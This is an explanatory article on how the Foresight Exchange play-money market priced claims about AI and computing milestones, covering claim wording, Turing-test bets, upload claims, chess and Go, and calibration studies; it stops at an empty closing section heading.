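# Foresight Exchange claims on artificial intelligence and computing milestones

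## How the Foresight Exchange worked and how a claim was written

The Foresight Exchange (FX), which opened in September 1994 as Idea Futures, let people on the web bet play money on whether stated events would happen by stated dates. Each event was described in a written claim, and the price of a bet on the claim served as a rough public estimate of its probability. Players wrote the claims themselves, so milestones in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) were listed alongside elections and celebrity trials. Where prices for such milestones survive, they are a dated record of what a small, technically minded crowd expected of machines in the 1990s and 2000s. Interpreting these prices requires knowing how bets paid out and how much the result could depend on a claim's wording.

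### Hanson's proposal

The idea of betting markets on scientific questions came from Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, who thought of it in 1988 while working as an AI researcher in California. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a history of the project in the archive of an Austrian digital-art prize, says that Hanson had joined the circle around Xanadu, a hypertext publishing venture meant to improve how academics argue, and turned to betting markets as an alternative when he began to doubt the plan. He tried them on his colleagues first. The blog Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* records a market at Xanadu in April 1989 on cold fusion, and another in May 1990 on whether the company would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died.

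Hanson's dated bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*, lists a conference paper and a newsletter article from 1990, then a 1992 article in *Extropy*, a journal of futurist ideas. That article, *Idea Futures*, argues that newspapers, peer review and government agencies all give the public some consensus of experts, but reward people for being popular or eloquent now and seldom for turning out to be right. Hanson observed that people who study a specific enough question for long enough usually come to agree, and that a futures market produces a price today for something whose value will only be known later. Hanson therefore proposed letting people trade now on what the later agreement will be. Anyone could see the price, and those who judged well would take money from those who judged badly. One question Hanson expected to interest *Extropy*'s readers was when AIs would compete for their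 jobs.

Traders buy and sell coupons that pay a fixed sum if a claim comes true and nothing otherwise. If a coupon that pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020 sells for 23 cents, Hanson reads the market as giving the landing about a 23% chance. A bank issues coupons in pairs, one for the claim and one against, and sells each pair for $1. Exactly one coupon in each pair will pay $1, so the bank takes no risk. Each coupon also names a judge and a judging date, and includes any clarifications of the claim's wording. Hanson expected that some claims would be hard to judge. His judges could postpone a decision, divide the payout between the two sides, or call all bets off. In the article's fictional example, the hero pays $100 just to have a judging group decide whether his claim is precise enough to be judged 21 years later.

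### The web version

Because gambling laws blocked a real-money market, Hanson designed a board game and an e-mail game, but neither caught on. In 1994 David McFadzean brought the *Extropy* article to a weekly discussion group of former graduate students at a University of Calgary bar. The group considered playing on paper but soon decided to try the World Wide Web. Sean Morgan and Mark James wrote most of the code at their employer, the Alberta Research Council, though it was not an official project, and both had to learn the programming language while writing it. According to Ars Electronica, they had a test version on 15 August and announced a public version on 23 September. Players could add their own claims from 6 October.

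About 30 people had joined within a month, and more than 600 by April 1995. The research council began to take an interest, and one department head called the game "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people". That June the game won first prize in the web category of the Prix Ars Electronica, though nobody had formally entered it. Growth then slowed. *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry* (Arar, 1995) reported about 1,200 participants in July, and Risk's *Idea futures invade Net* (1995) reported 1,500 in November. A later version of Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* still gives just over 1,500, betting on more than 200 questions. Any price in this market reflects the opinions of only some of these participants.

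The founders tried to turn the game into a business in 1995 and failed. Co-founder Ken Kittlitz told Midas Oracle that the attempt "quickly revealed our lack of business experience". The game carried on with volunteers. Its name changed between November 1995, when Risk still wrote of idea futures on the original site, and August 1999, when Kittlitz signed *Status of Idea Futures Project* as administrator of the Foresight Exchange. Kittlitz (1999) says only that the software "eventually became" the exchange. The new name is easily confused with that of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that used the same software for a separate market among its Senior Associates. A Midas Oracle timeline that dates from after the end of 2008 describes the exchange as a running market, but whether it still operates is unclear.

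### One claim from posting to payout

In a hypothetical example, a player in 1996 proposes the claim "A computer will pass the Turing test by 31 December 2005", meaning that a program will pass for human in a typed conversation.

Posting a claim cost $50 in play money, which in 1995 was a player's whole weekly allowance. One of the founders told Arar that the fee was meant to stop people from swamping the site with questions. Before paying it, a prudent author took a draft to the exchange's mailing lists, where other players criticised the wording. AI was an acceptable subject. The organisers turned away sports, but Ray (2006), in *Finance, the Wisdom of Crowds, and "Uncannily Accurate" Predictions*, lists ten categories of claim, from disasters to British politics, and AI presumably came under "Science & Technology". Each claim also needed a judge other than its owner, and the exchange found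 one among its volunteers. Sampathkumar (2006), in *Technological Forecasting by Artificial Asset Markets*, notes that claims normally had a judge from the day they were created, so traders could take into account who would decide.

FX had no dealer, so once a claim opened, a player had to post an offer and wait for someone to take it. If Anna offers 30 cents for a Yes coupon, Ben, who thinks the deadline is far too early, can take the other side by paying 70 cents for a No coupon. Together they have put up one dollar, and on the due date the judge decides which of them gets all of it.

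| Judge's decision | Anna (Yes, paid 30 cents) | Ben (No, paid 70 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| True | receives $1, gains 70 cents | receives nothing, loses 70 cents |
| False | receives nothing, loses 30 cents | receives $1, gains 30 cents |

The link between price and probability follows from this table. If Anna believes the claim has a probability *p* of coming true, her expected gain in cents is 70*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 30, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.30. Ben's expected gain is the same expression with the sign reversed, so he would want the bet only if he puts *p* below 0.30. A trade at 30 therefore shows that one person thought 30% was too low and another thought it was too high.

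Neither has to wait until 2005. If a striking program appears in 1999 and others start paying 55 cents for a Yes coupon, Anna can sell hers and keep a profit of 25 cents even if the claim later fails. A former player suspected, in the 2003 post *Idea Futures meme spreads*, that success came as much from guessing where the consensus would move as from guessing the future.

### Reading the quotes

The site showed three prices for each claim: the bid, which was the most anyone was offering for a Yes coupon; the ask, the least anyone would accept for one; and the price of the last sale. Suppose Anna and Ben's claim later shows a bid of 25 and an ask of 35. Someone who thinks the true chance is 45% should buy at 35. Someone who thinks it is 10% should sell at 25 or, equivalently, buy a No coupon for 75. Someone whose estimate is between 25% and 35% has no reason to take either offer. The bid and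 ask therefore support only an estimate of "somewhere between 25 and 35", and quoting the midpoint, 30, would be too precise. The last sale may be months old and may lie outside that range.

The gap between bid and ask could be narrower in real quotes, such as those Arar copied down in July 1995. A claim that Catholic priests would be allowed to marry by 2005 stood at 18 bid and 23 asked, with a last sale at 20. Bill Clinton's re-election stood at 36 bid and 42 asked, with a last sale at 36, and a reader who bought at 42 collected a dollar after he won the 1996 election. Kittlitz told Midas Oracle that FX claims often had very wide gaps between bid and ask and very little trading. An automatic trader that always quotes a price would have helped. Hanson's 1992 article had described one, but in August 2005 it was still on the wish list in Kittlitz's *ideafutures Project Page* (2005).

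Some claims, known as scaled claims, could pay out part of the full amount, so their prices can't be read as probabilities. Sampathkumar gives the example of a coupon that pays the full dollar if an event happens before a set date and ten cents less for each month of delay. A price of 60 on such a coupon is an estimate that the event will happen roughly four months after the date.

Even on a Yes-or-No claim, the price could differ from the probability anyone actually assigned. *The Power of Play*, a statistical study of web market games, found FX prices reliable overall. But O'Connor (2003), in *Foresight Exchange*, found that two of the busier claims in July 2003 were trading at 95 and 93 cents, though they stated only that 1 January 2007 and 1 January 2015 would exist. O'Connor attributed the discount to players' limited funds. A buyer at 95 cents had to lock up the money for nearly three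 and a half years to earn five cents, and could probably find a better use for it. This problem grows with the length of the deadline, and AI claims tended to have long deadlines.

### What counts as passing

This arithmetic assumes that Anna and Ben were betting on the same thing, but they could have read "A computer will pass the Turing test" differently. In the version that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The machine does better the more often questioners get it wrong. Turing set no pass mark, but he forecast that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People have since treated that forecast as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of questioners for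 five minutes.

Anna may have had this in mind, while Ben may have been thinking of a panel of AI specialists with two hours each. They could then agree completely about the progress of computers and still trade at 30, each believing they got a good price.

The choice of questioner matters because a specialist knows where programs fail, while a member of the public may just chat. The length of the test matters because a program can fill five minutes with jokes and changes of subject, but in two hours the questioner can return to an earlier answer or teach the program a new game and see whether it learns. The pass mark can matter more than either, because changing it can greatly change the price a claim justifies for the same program. If a program has a one-in-five chance of fooling each of ten questioners, independently of the others, its probability of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰,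 or about 89%. The probability falls to 32% if it must fool at least three, and to 3% if it must fool at least five.

A deadline creates another problem, because a claim of this form usually comes true if *any* attempt succeeds in time. If that program entered ten yearly contests under the three-in-ten rule without improving, it would have about a 98% chance of passing at least once.

Spelling out every condition of a claim leaves the judge little to interpret. For example, a claim might require that by 31 December 2005, in a test announced beforehand, at least five of ten questioners with degrees in computer science mistake a program for a person after thirty minutes of conversation on any subject. But somebody has to organise that test, and if nobody does, the claim fails however good the programs are. The price of a tightly worded claim therefore reflects both the chance that machines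 can do the task and the chance that someone stages the required demonstration. Claims outside AI had the same problem in milder forms. In *Idea Futures meme spreads*, a former player recalls a claim on human cloning that required the clone to live to the age of one, a condition that a trader who read only the title would have missed.

Another option is to ask about opinion instead of the event itself. The legal scholar Tom W. Bell invented a claim that heat waves are linked to earthquakes, worded so that it comes true if professional geophysicists embrace the theory within twenty years, with a named outsider as judge. A similar AI claim might ask whether most researchers in the field accept that a computer has passed. The claim would not have to define the test, but the judge would have to decide what counts as acceptance, and traders would have to guess that decision. A more recent play-money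 question, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, uses rules from Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers. It still includes a substitute test in case Long Bets disappears, and a ruling by the moderators in case the result is ambiguous.

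## Claims about machine intelligence, game-playing and brain uploading

No wording or dated price has been found for any Foresight Exchange claim on the Turing test, human-level AI, machine translation, chess or Go, the claims most people would want to look up. The best surviving AI prices from the period come from a different and much smaller market, in which the Foresight Institute let its Senior Associates, a group of supporters, bet real money.

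### Prices that reporters copied from the public exchange

Reporters who visited FX in its first two years mostly reported prices that would amuse their readers. Arar found coupons on nudity on American network television by 1999 on offer at 80 cents, and coupons on a presidential run by Colin Powell at 21 cents. *A real marketplace of ideas* (Johnson, 1995) gave odds of 9% that Quebec would vote to separate, 15% that cold fusion would be proven and 30% that someone would discover an AIDS vaccine by 2000. *The Futures Look Bright for Internet Market Sites* (Akst, 1996) reported a last trade of 5 on proof of alien abductions. These reports mention only one computing claim, on whether Microsoft would release Windows 95 on time, and give no price for it.

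The claims here most similar to AI claims are those about cold fusion and an AIDS vaccine, since both were technical breakthroughs with devoted believers. Neither arrived by 2000. Hanson wrote in June 1996 that the odds in play-money markets were "often too optimistic", though he thought the markets did pretty well considering. Prices for claims about thinking machines may also have been somewhat higher than the evidence justified, but two failed breakthroughs and one remark are weak evidence of that.

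FX's prices for AI claims may well survive somewhere. According to Ars Electronica, from 25 November 1994 the exchange automatically posted its current odds to newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. The organisers matched claims to newsgroups by topic, so claims about the O. J. Simpson trial went to a newsgroup about Simpson, and a claim on computer chess would presumably have gone to one for chess players. The exchange also had a separate mailing list for computer-related claims.

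Any price from those archives would need its exact date. Duane Hewitt, one of the founders, told Arar that current events heavily influenced the market. Johnson reports that a claim on Tony Blair becoming the next British prime minister fell from 70 to 50 within days, after Prime Minister John Major called a leadership contest. A chess price from the week after a famous computer victory would be very weak evidence of what players had expected a year earlier.

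### The Senior Associates market

The Foresight Institute opened its market at the Senior Associates' annual meeting in 1999, with questions tied to its interest in future technologies. The market had its own traders and claims, so its prices are not FX prices. The main record is the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). Glitches had kept the system out of use in the months after the 1999 meeting, and Hanson, Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert came to the 2000 gathering to show people how to trade.

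That gathering added $1,300 to the market. The institute put the money into a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and adjusted new deposits for changes in the fund's value. Unlike a stake on FX, a stake in a claim due in 2030 could therefore grow with the stock market while its owner waited. But with only $1,300 spread over a list of claims, one determined person could move a price a long way.

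The table gives every price in the institute's report. Each range runs from bid to ask, in cents.

| Claim | Symbol | Deadline | After the 1999 gathering | Mid-2000 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | AI1upl | none given | not yet listed | 52–55 | no ruling known |
| An upload will happen | upld30 | before 2030 | not yet listed | 20–60 | deadline still ahead |
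| Someone will win the Feynman Grand Prize | not given | 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 | apparently lapsed without a winner |
| Same | not given | 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 | apparently lapsed without a winner |
| Same | not given | 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 | apparently lapsed without a winner |
| Someone will make reliable computing elements using protein synthesis | prfs15 or prad15 | 2015 | 81–94 | 50–60 | no ruling known |
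| World product will double in 2025–30 | 5yWPx2 | 2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 | deadline still ahead |

### Uploads or designed AI

The two claims on uploading came out of a Friday-evening discussion at the 2000 gathering. AI1upl defines an upload as an intelligence created by directly reading structure from a particular brain. The alternative is an AI that people design or train without copying anyone.

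The discussion probably took place at the Palo Alto meeting of 19–21 May 2000, whose theme was "Confronting Singularity". The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session on the risks of runaway AI, led by Peter Voss. Participants were to assume that human-level AI was possible, would probably arrive in 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and could then redesign itself better than people could. These were premises for an exercise, so they don't show what the members believed, but an organiser evidently felt able to ask this audience to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2030.

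At 52–55, traders gave uploads slightly better than even odds of coming first. That looks odd now, but *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) helps explain it. The essay starts from the possibility that people learn to model small units of the brain, and so can move whole minds into computers, before they learn to make human-level AI. Engineers would need good models of the parts, but they could copy the arrangement of those parts from a living brain. Hanson expected that minds that could be copied quickly and cheaply would multiply, wages would fall, and total wealth would rise. Hanson was present when the claim opened, so the idea had at least one advocate there.

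The order of arrival mattered to this circle for another reason. In *Foresight 2010*, Peter (2010) describes a lunch at a Foresight conference ten years later where Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were still arguing about it. They disagreed over whether new intelligences would have many different sets of goals, as a society of uploads would, or a single set, as in Yudkowsky's plan for a "Friendly AI".

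AI1upl gives no information about timing. A trader who expected the first machine intelligence in 2010 and another who expected it in 2200 could both be willing to pay 53. Its companion, upld30, has a date only for uploads. Although the institute's announcement said the new pair concerned "how and when AI will appear", no claim in its report gave a date for AI arriving by any other route. These prices therefore can't show when the Senior Associates expected human-level AI.

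Nobody has uploaded a human brain, and the conversational programs of the 2020s learned mostly from text, without scans of any particular person. On a plain reading, AI1upl becomes false as soon as a judge accepts one of those programs as an intelligence in a computer. The word "intelligence" is vague, however, and holders of Yes coupons could dispute its meaning for years.

### What the gaps between bid and ask say

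The gap was 3 points on AI1upl and 40 on upld30. Buying both sides of upld30 at once would have cost 60 for Yes and 80 for No and paid 100 whatever the outcome, a loss of 40. The same trade on AI1upl would have lost 3.

The institute told readers to take each range as the region where participants thought the realistic odds lay, and it called the range on upld30 "indecisive". This reading works better for narrow ranges than for wide ones. Posting the two offers on AI1upl meant putting money at risk, so they reflected a fairly definite opinion, though possibly that of only one or two people. A 40-point gap could mean that the members had no idea when uploading would come, or equally that several of them had firm views between 20 and 60 and didn't bother to post an offer.

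The claim on world product has the same ambiguity. Between the two gatherings, its midpoint rose only from 34 to 37.5, but the gap widened from 8 points to 25. The institute called the later range "more conservative" because it reflected less certainty in both directions, but a trader withdrawing an offer after the 1999 meeting would have produced the same change.

Hanson wrote this claim to detect a break in economic history. He suggested that if the world economy began to double every 5 years instead of every 15, something fundamental would have changed. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of about 4.7% a year, and doubling in 5 years takes about 14.9%. If growth in the first of the five years is only 3%, the other four must average 18%. The claim's advantage over AI1upl is that a judge can settle it from economic statistics without deciding what intelligence is. It would also cover the kind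 of boom that Hanson expected from uploads in his essay, whichever technology caused it.

### The Feynman Grand Prize and the protein computers

The Feynman Grand Prize, which the institute had promised to the first person or group to meet set criteria in nanotechnology, was the most contested subject among the Senior Associates. During the 2000 gathering, someone decided that an award was quite likely by 2010 and nearly certain by 2015, and bought every coupon available below 90. Other members quickly bid the prices back down in response, but all three still ended higher than in 1999.

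An award by 2010 would also count as an award by 2015 and by 2020, so the three prices together imply a timetable. The midpoints of the mid-2000 price ranges roughly imply a 27.5% chance of an award by 2010, 17.5% for 2011–15, 25% for 2016–20 and 30% for later or never. Impala's *The Foresight Institute*, a profile with programme entries for 2023, still says the prize "will be awarded", which implies that nobody had won it by any of the three deadlines. If so, the enthusiast who paid up to 90 would have lost all of it. The three failures reflect a single mistaken expectation, though, because anyone who thought the prize was close would have been wrong on all three claims.

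The claim on protein-based computing moved furthest, from 81–94 down to 50–60. Part of the fall may reflect doubt about what the claim meant. In July 2000 the institute published an appeal, *Help with IF Claims on Protein Synthesis*, asking readers to help clarify the wording of two claims, prfs15 and prad15, and make sure that they meant "what was intended". The claims required a binary adder, a circuit that adds numbers, and a finite state machine, a device that steps between a fixed set of conditions according to its inputs. Members had traded on the subject at over 80 cents the year before. The institute's report on the gathering mentions only one protein claim, and it is unclear which of the two its prices belong to.

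### Chess and Go

FX's prices for chess and Go claims are missing, but the events that would have decided such claims are well documented. According to The Spectator (1997), Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in 1996 and lost to it 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. A claim that a computer would beat the world champion in a match by 2000 would have come true with that one-point loss.

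A claim that required a second victory would have faced a different problem, because IBM refused to let Deep Blue play again. The Spectator's writer had predicted this after the match and bet on it, and in October 1997 was planning to collect the winnings in magnums of champagne. The bet was sensible because a company's response to a publicity success was easier to foresee than the progress of chess programs.

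A computer victory at Go looked much further off. Deep Blue relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, and David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s, considered brute-force search worthless in Go. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at the game. Less than twenty years later, in January 2016, scientists at Google's AI company DeepMind announced that their program, AlphaGo, had beaten a professional player (Dunham, 2016, *Man vs machine*).

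The exact wording of a Go claim would have changed the date it came true by a year and a half. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. A claim with a deadline of 31 December 2015 would therefore have come true if it required beating "a professional", but not if it required beating a top player. A judge who ruled on the "professional" version on 1 January 2016 would have wrongly declared it false, because DeepMind didn't announce the win over Fan Hui until three months after the match.

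### The Turing test and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a well-documented $20,000 wager on the statement that by 2029 no computer or "machine intelligence" will have passed the Turing test. Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, bet for the statement, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against it. The money goes to charity: to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

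The programmer Hal Finney (2002), in *Long Bets Foundation*, pointed out that two people's willingness to bet at even odds reveals hardly anything about how likely the event is. Kurzweil could have made his bet whether he put the chance of a pass at 55% or at 99%. A single trade on FX has the same weakness, but anyone else who disagrees with the price can trade too, and the price keeps moving as long as people want to trade. Finney wanted Long Bets to run a market like Hanson's alongside each bet.

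Finney also complained that very few of the wagers anticipated the technological changes "which we foresee in the next several decades". "We" meant the Extropians, an online group that *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as techno-optimist, transhumanist and libertarian, with Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney among its prominent members. FX's founders had announced their game on the group's mailing list in 1994, and the Foresight Institute listed Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate in July 2000. The optimism on the Extropians' list and in the Senior Associates' prices therefore came partly from the same people, and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

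Kapor and Kurzweil defined their test in detail. Under the rules quoted in the Manifold question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils online for two hours each, and then the judges vote. A session needs at least three such trials, which means at least 72 hours of interviews, 18 of them with the computer.

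Programs have already passed shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then say which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right in only 27% of tests, far below the 70% that Turing had forecast for 2000. An FX claim with Turing's five-minute limit and a deadline of 2005 or 2010 would presumably have failed, but the same claim with a deadline of 2025 would have had a strong case for payment.

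The bet runs until 2029, and it is unclear whether anyone had staged its full test by late 2026. In late 2025, forecasters favoured Kurzweil, but by very different margins. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October, with 525 forecasters. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a question listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% in November for a pass by the end of 2029. The two groups may have disagreed about how well a program can hold up over two hours, about whether a committee will find the judges, the foils and the 72 hours in time, or both.

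## Whether the prices can be read as probabilities

At least some FX players read prices as probabilities. In August 1997, a claim that a missile had brought down TWA flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York the year before, was trading at 2 to 3. Finney (1997), in *Re: TWA flight 800*, took this to mean that traders saw a 2–3% chance. But the claim paid only if two major newspapers reported the missile story as fact before 2000, and Finney noted that a successful cover-up would make the claim fail even if the story was true. A claim can also pay out when the idea behind it is false. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), a survey of the field, mentions an FX claim that a scientific study would find astrology good at describing personality. If enough people run such studies, one will probably get a positive result by chance, so a high price on that claim would be no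 evidence for astrology.

At best, a price is the probability that a judge will find the written conditions met. One can check FX prices against results to see whether they were accurate even in that sense.

### The 161 finished claims

David Pennock of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and three colleagues tested whether FX prices matched how often claims came true. They published the results as a letter in *Science* in February 2001, as a longer technical report, *The Power of Play*, and as a conference paper. They took 161 FX claims that had retired by 8 September 2000, meaning that trading had ended and the result was known. For each claim, they looked up a price from before it expired. They then grouped claims with similar prices and counted how many in each group came true.

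Prices are calibrated if claims priced at 20 cents come true about 20% of the time. A single claim can't show whether prices are calibrated, because a claim priced at 20 cents should sometimes come true. Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* reports that FX claims in the sample priced at 20 or 80 cents came true about 20% or 80% of the time. Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science* quotes the answer given in the *Science* letter to whether prices from a play-money game can be trusted: "To an extent, yes". Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) went further in their conference paper, *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games*, calling FX prices reliable indicators of future developments in science and technology.

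A sample of 161 claims is small for testing whether prices match probabilities. Divided evenly into ten price groups, it would give about 16 claims per group. If the true rate in one group were 20%, about three of its claims should come true, but luck alone would often produce anything from two to five, or 12% to 31%. The study is good evidence that FX prices weren't wildly wrong, but it is too small to distinguish a correct price of 20 from one that should have been 13.

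The bigger problem for AI claims is that the sample included only claims that had already been settled. FX was six years old in September 2000, so no claim in the sample could have run for longer than that. A claim with a 2020 deadline could be included only if it was settled early, and for most such claims that could happen only if the event occurred. Long-range claims that were slowly failing were still open, so Pennock and colleagues couldn't count them.

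### Three forecasts from early 2001

NEC's press release for *The Power of Play* listed three FX claims that were still open. Traders put the confirmed discovery by 2005 of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists had predicted but not yet seen, at 77%. They put a cure for HIV by 2005 at 14% and a moon base by 2025 at 50%.

None of the three happened in time. Physics World reported that physicists at Fermilab were still trying to find the Higgs before CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider switched on. The new collider found it only in July 2012, according to garrett (2015), in *Garrett Lisi's Superparticle Bet With Frank Wilczek*. No record of the judge's ruling on the FX claim has been found, but it is hard to see how the judge could have ruled it true. HIV had no cure in 2005, and there is still no moon base in December 2026.

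The three failures are weaker evidence against the prices than they seem. If all three prices were right and the events were independent, the chance of three failures was 0.23 × 0.86 × 0.50, or about 10%. NEC also presumably chose the examples because they were interesting, and people may tend to overprice exciting claims.

The Higgs price does look high beside what a bookmaker offered later. In August 2004, *Taking a chance on physics* (Dumé, 2004) reported that Ladbrokes was offering six to one on CERN finding the particle by the end of the decade. Those odds correspond to a probability of 14%, and the bookmaker's own estimate was probably lower, since bookmakers set odds to make a profit. Three and a half years without a discovery justified some fall from 77%, but the bookmaker was also allowing about five more years. Betting with real money didn't reliably prevent overpricing either.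 In the forum thread *Tradition of physics wagers*, someone preparing a magazine feature on physicists' bets was surprised that a market on an early discovery still stood at 20%, and thought 50% was optimistic for a 2010 version.

### What it costs to wait

Even traders with perfectly sensible opinions may leave a wrong price alone if correcting it means tying up money for decades. Suppose Anna believes a claim has probability *p*, its deadline is *T* years away, and she can earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere. A Yes coupon at price *P* is worth *p* to her on average when it pays. The same money invested elsewhere would have become *P*(1 + *r*)^*T*. She therefore buys Yes only if

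*P* < *p* / (1 + *r*)^*T*.

A No coupon costs 1 − *P* and is worth 1 − *p* on average, so by the same reasoning she buys No only if

*P* > 1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*.

With *p* = 0.5, *r* = 5% and *T* = 20, the two limits are about 0.19 and 0.81. Anna thinks the right price is 50, but she does nothing if the price is 25 or 75.

A trade also needs a second person, and on FX both of them lock up their stakes. Putting the two conditions together shows that a Yes buyer and a No buyer can agree on a price only if their probabilities differ by more than (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1. At 5% a year this gives:

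| Years to deadline | Prices at which someone who believes 50% won't trade | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–52 | more than 5 points |
| 5 | 39–61 | more than 28 points |
| 10 | 31–69 | more than 63 points |
| 20 | 19–81 | no disagreement is large enough |

After a little over 14 years, the required disagreement exceeds 100 points. Even if one person were certain that a machine will pass the Turing test and another were certain that it won't, there would then be no price at which both preferred betting to keeping their money in the bank.

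People may trade on distant claims because they enjoy it or because they hope to sell before the claims are settled. If they hope to sell early, the price becomes a forecast of opinion on the exchange.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out a version of this model and showed that waiting also tends to bias the price towards 50. When a Yes coupon costs 80, its buyers tie up four times as much as the people betting against them, so more of them drop out and the price falls. Below 50, more buyers of No drop out and the price rises. Page and Clemen also studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. Events priced at 20 happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 happened 87.4% of the time, and the bias was stronger more than 100 days before the end. This evidence suggests that a low price on a remote AI milestone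 was probably still too high. How much too high is unknown, because the longest market in their data ran for 649 days.

Players couldn't deposit FX dollars in a bank, so for them *r* means the return available on other claims. For a skilled player it might be large. Page and Clemen point out that someone who averages 2% a trade gives up more than 10% by missing five trades. But O'Connor's two claims on the existence of future dates measure this return directly. At 95 cents, the claim on 2007 earned its buyer about 1.5% a year, and at 93 cents the claim on 2015 earned about 0.6%. Some players evidently had idle money and would accept a very low return on it. At 1.5%, the range in which Anna ignores a twenty-year claim shrinks to 37–63, and at 0.6% it shrinks to 44–56. So the lock-up problem on FX was real but probably much milder than the 5% example suggests.

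The Senior Associates market invests stakes in a share fund. If Anna would have held shares anyway, the growth of the stakes appears on both sides of her calculation and cancels out, so she should buy Yes at any price below *p*. The 40-point gap on the claim about uploading before 2030 must therefore have had some other cause, such as a shortage of traders.

A recent experiment also suggests that the shortage of traders matters more than the bias. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had AI language models trade on events whose true probabilities were fixed in advance. The events were either four days or two years away, and open positions either earned interest or didn't. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from Page and Clemen. But Maresca's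 traders had equally good information at both distances, which real traders seldom have, so part of the Intrade result may come from traders knowing less about distant events.

The effect on participation was much larger. The simulated traders committed 75% of their wealth to the market when the event was four days away and 17% when it was two years away. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 62% and removed about 83% of the damage to accuracy. Of the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, which is too recent to show how interest affects real long-range prices. The language models in the simulation may also be more patient and less playful than the people who used FX.

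### Play money and thin trading

FX traders could not lose anything that mattered, which is the obvious objection to reading FX prices as probabilities. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested whether real money makes prices more accurate. They compared TradeSports, where people bet real money, with the play-money site NewsFutures on 208 American football games in autumn 2003, using the last price before noon on the day of each game. The average price of the favourite was 65.1 on TradeSports, where favourites won 65.9% of the time, and 65.6 on NewsFutures, where they won 66.8%. The average logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner, was −0.631 on both. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues speculate that real money makes people work harder for information, while play money gives more weight to good forecasters,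 because people can get rich in play money only by having been right before.

But these were same-day forecasts, with about 100 NewsFutures traders on a typical game. Over a longer period, prices on the two kinds of market could differ widely. In August 2003, more than a year before the American presidential election, George W. Bush was priced at 67 on real-money exchanges and 50 on NewsFutures, according to Wolfers and Zitzewitz. Traders couldn't profit from the difference because play money can't be exchanged for dollars. Bush won, but one election isn't enough to tell which price was more accurate.

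The best recent evidence on play money also comes from short-term questions. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that Manifold's prices on outside events, such as elections and technology releases, were off by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Half of those markets were due to close within about 33 days of opening. Prices were less accurate in markets where people asked about their own goals. Those outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, except where the person wouldn't have wanted the outcome. This is weak evidence that FX's AI prices were too high, even though many FX players hoped for thinking machines, because predicting whether a stranger will stick to a gym plan is very different from predicting progress in AI.

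Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which random trades on Manifold moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders. FX prices were probably more vulnerable to such trades, because FX had no automatic trader like Manifold's. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a large forecasting competition and found that markets of FX's type were less accurate than markets with an automatic trader.

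Distant claims probably had the fewest traders. *A Web Game for Predicting Some Futures* (Alexander, 2009) describes a play-money market on technology in higher education with about 220 players and a dozen open questions. The players preferred questions lasting weeks or months to ones lasting a year or more. If FX players were similar, the price of an AI claim due in 2020 might have reflected the opinions of only two or three people, including the person who wrote the claim.

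### In defence of the prices

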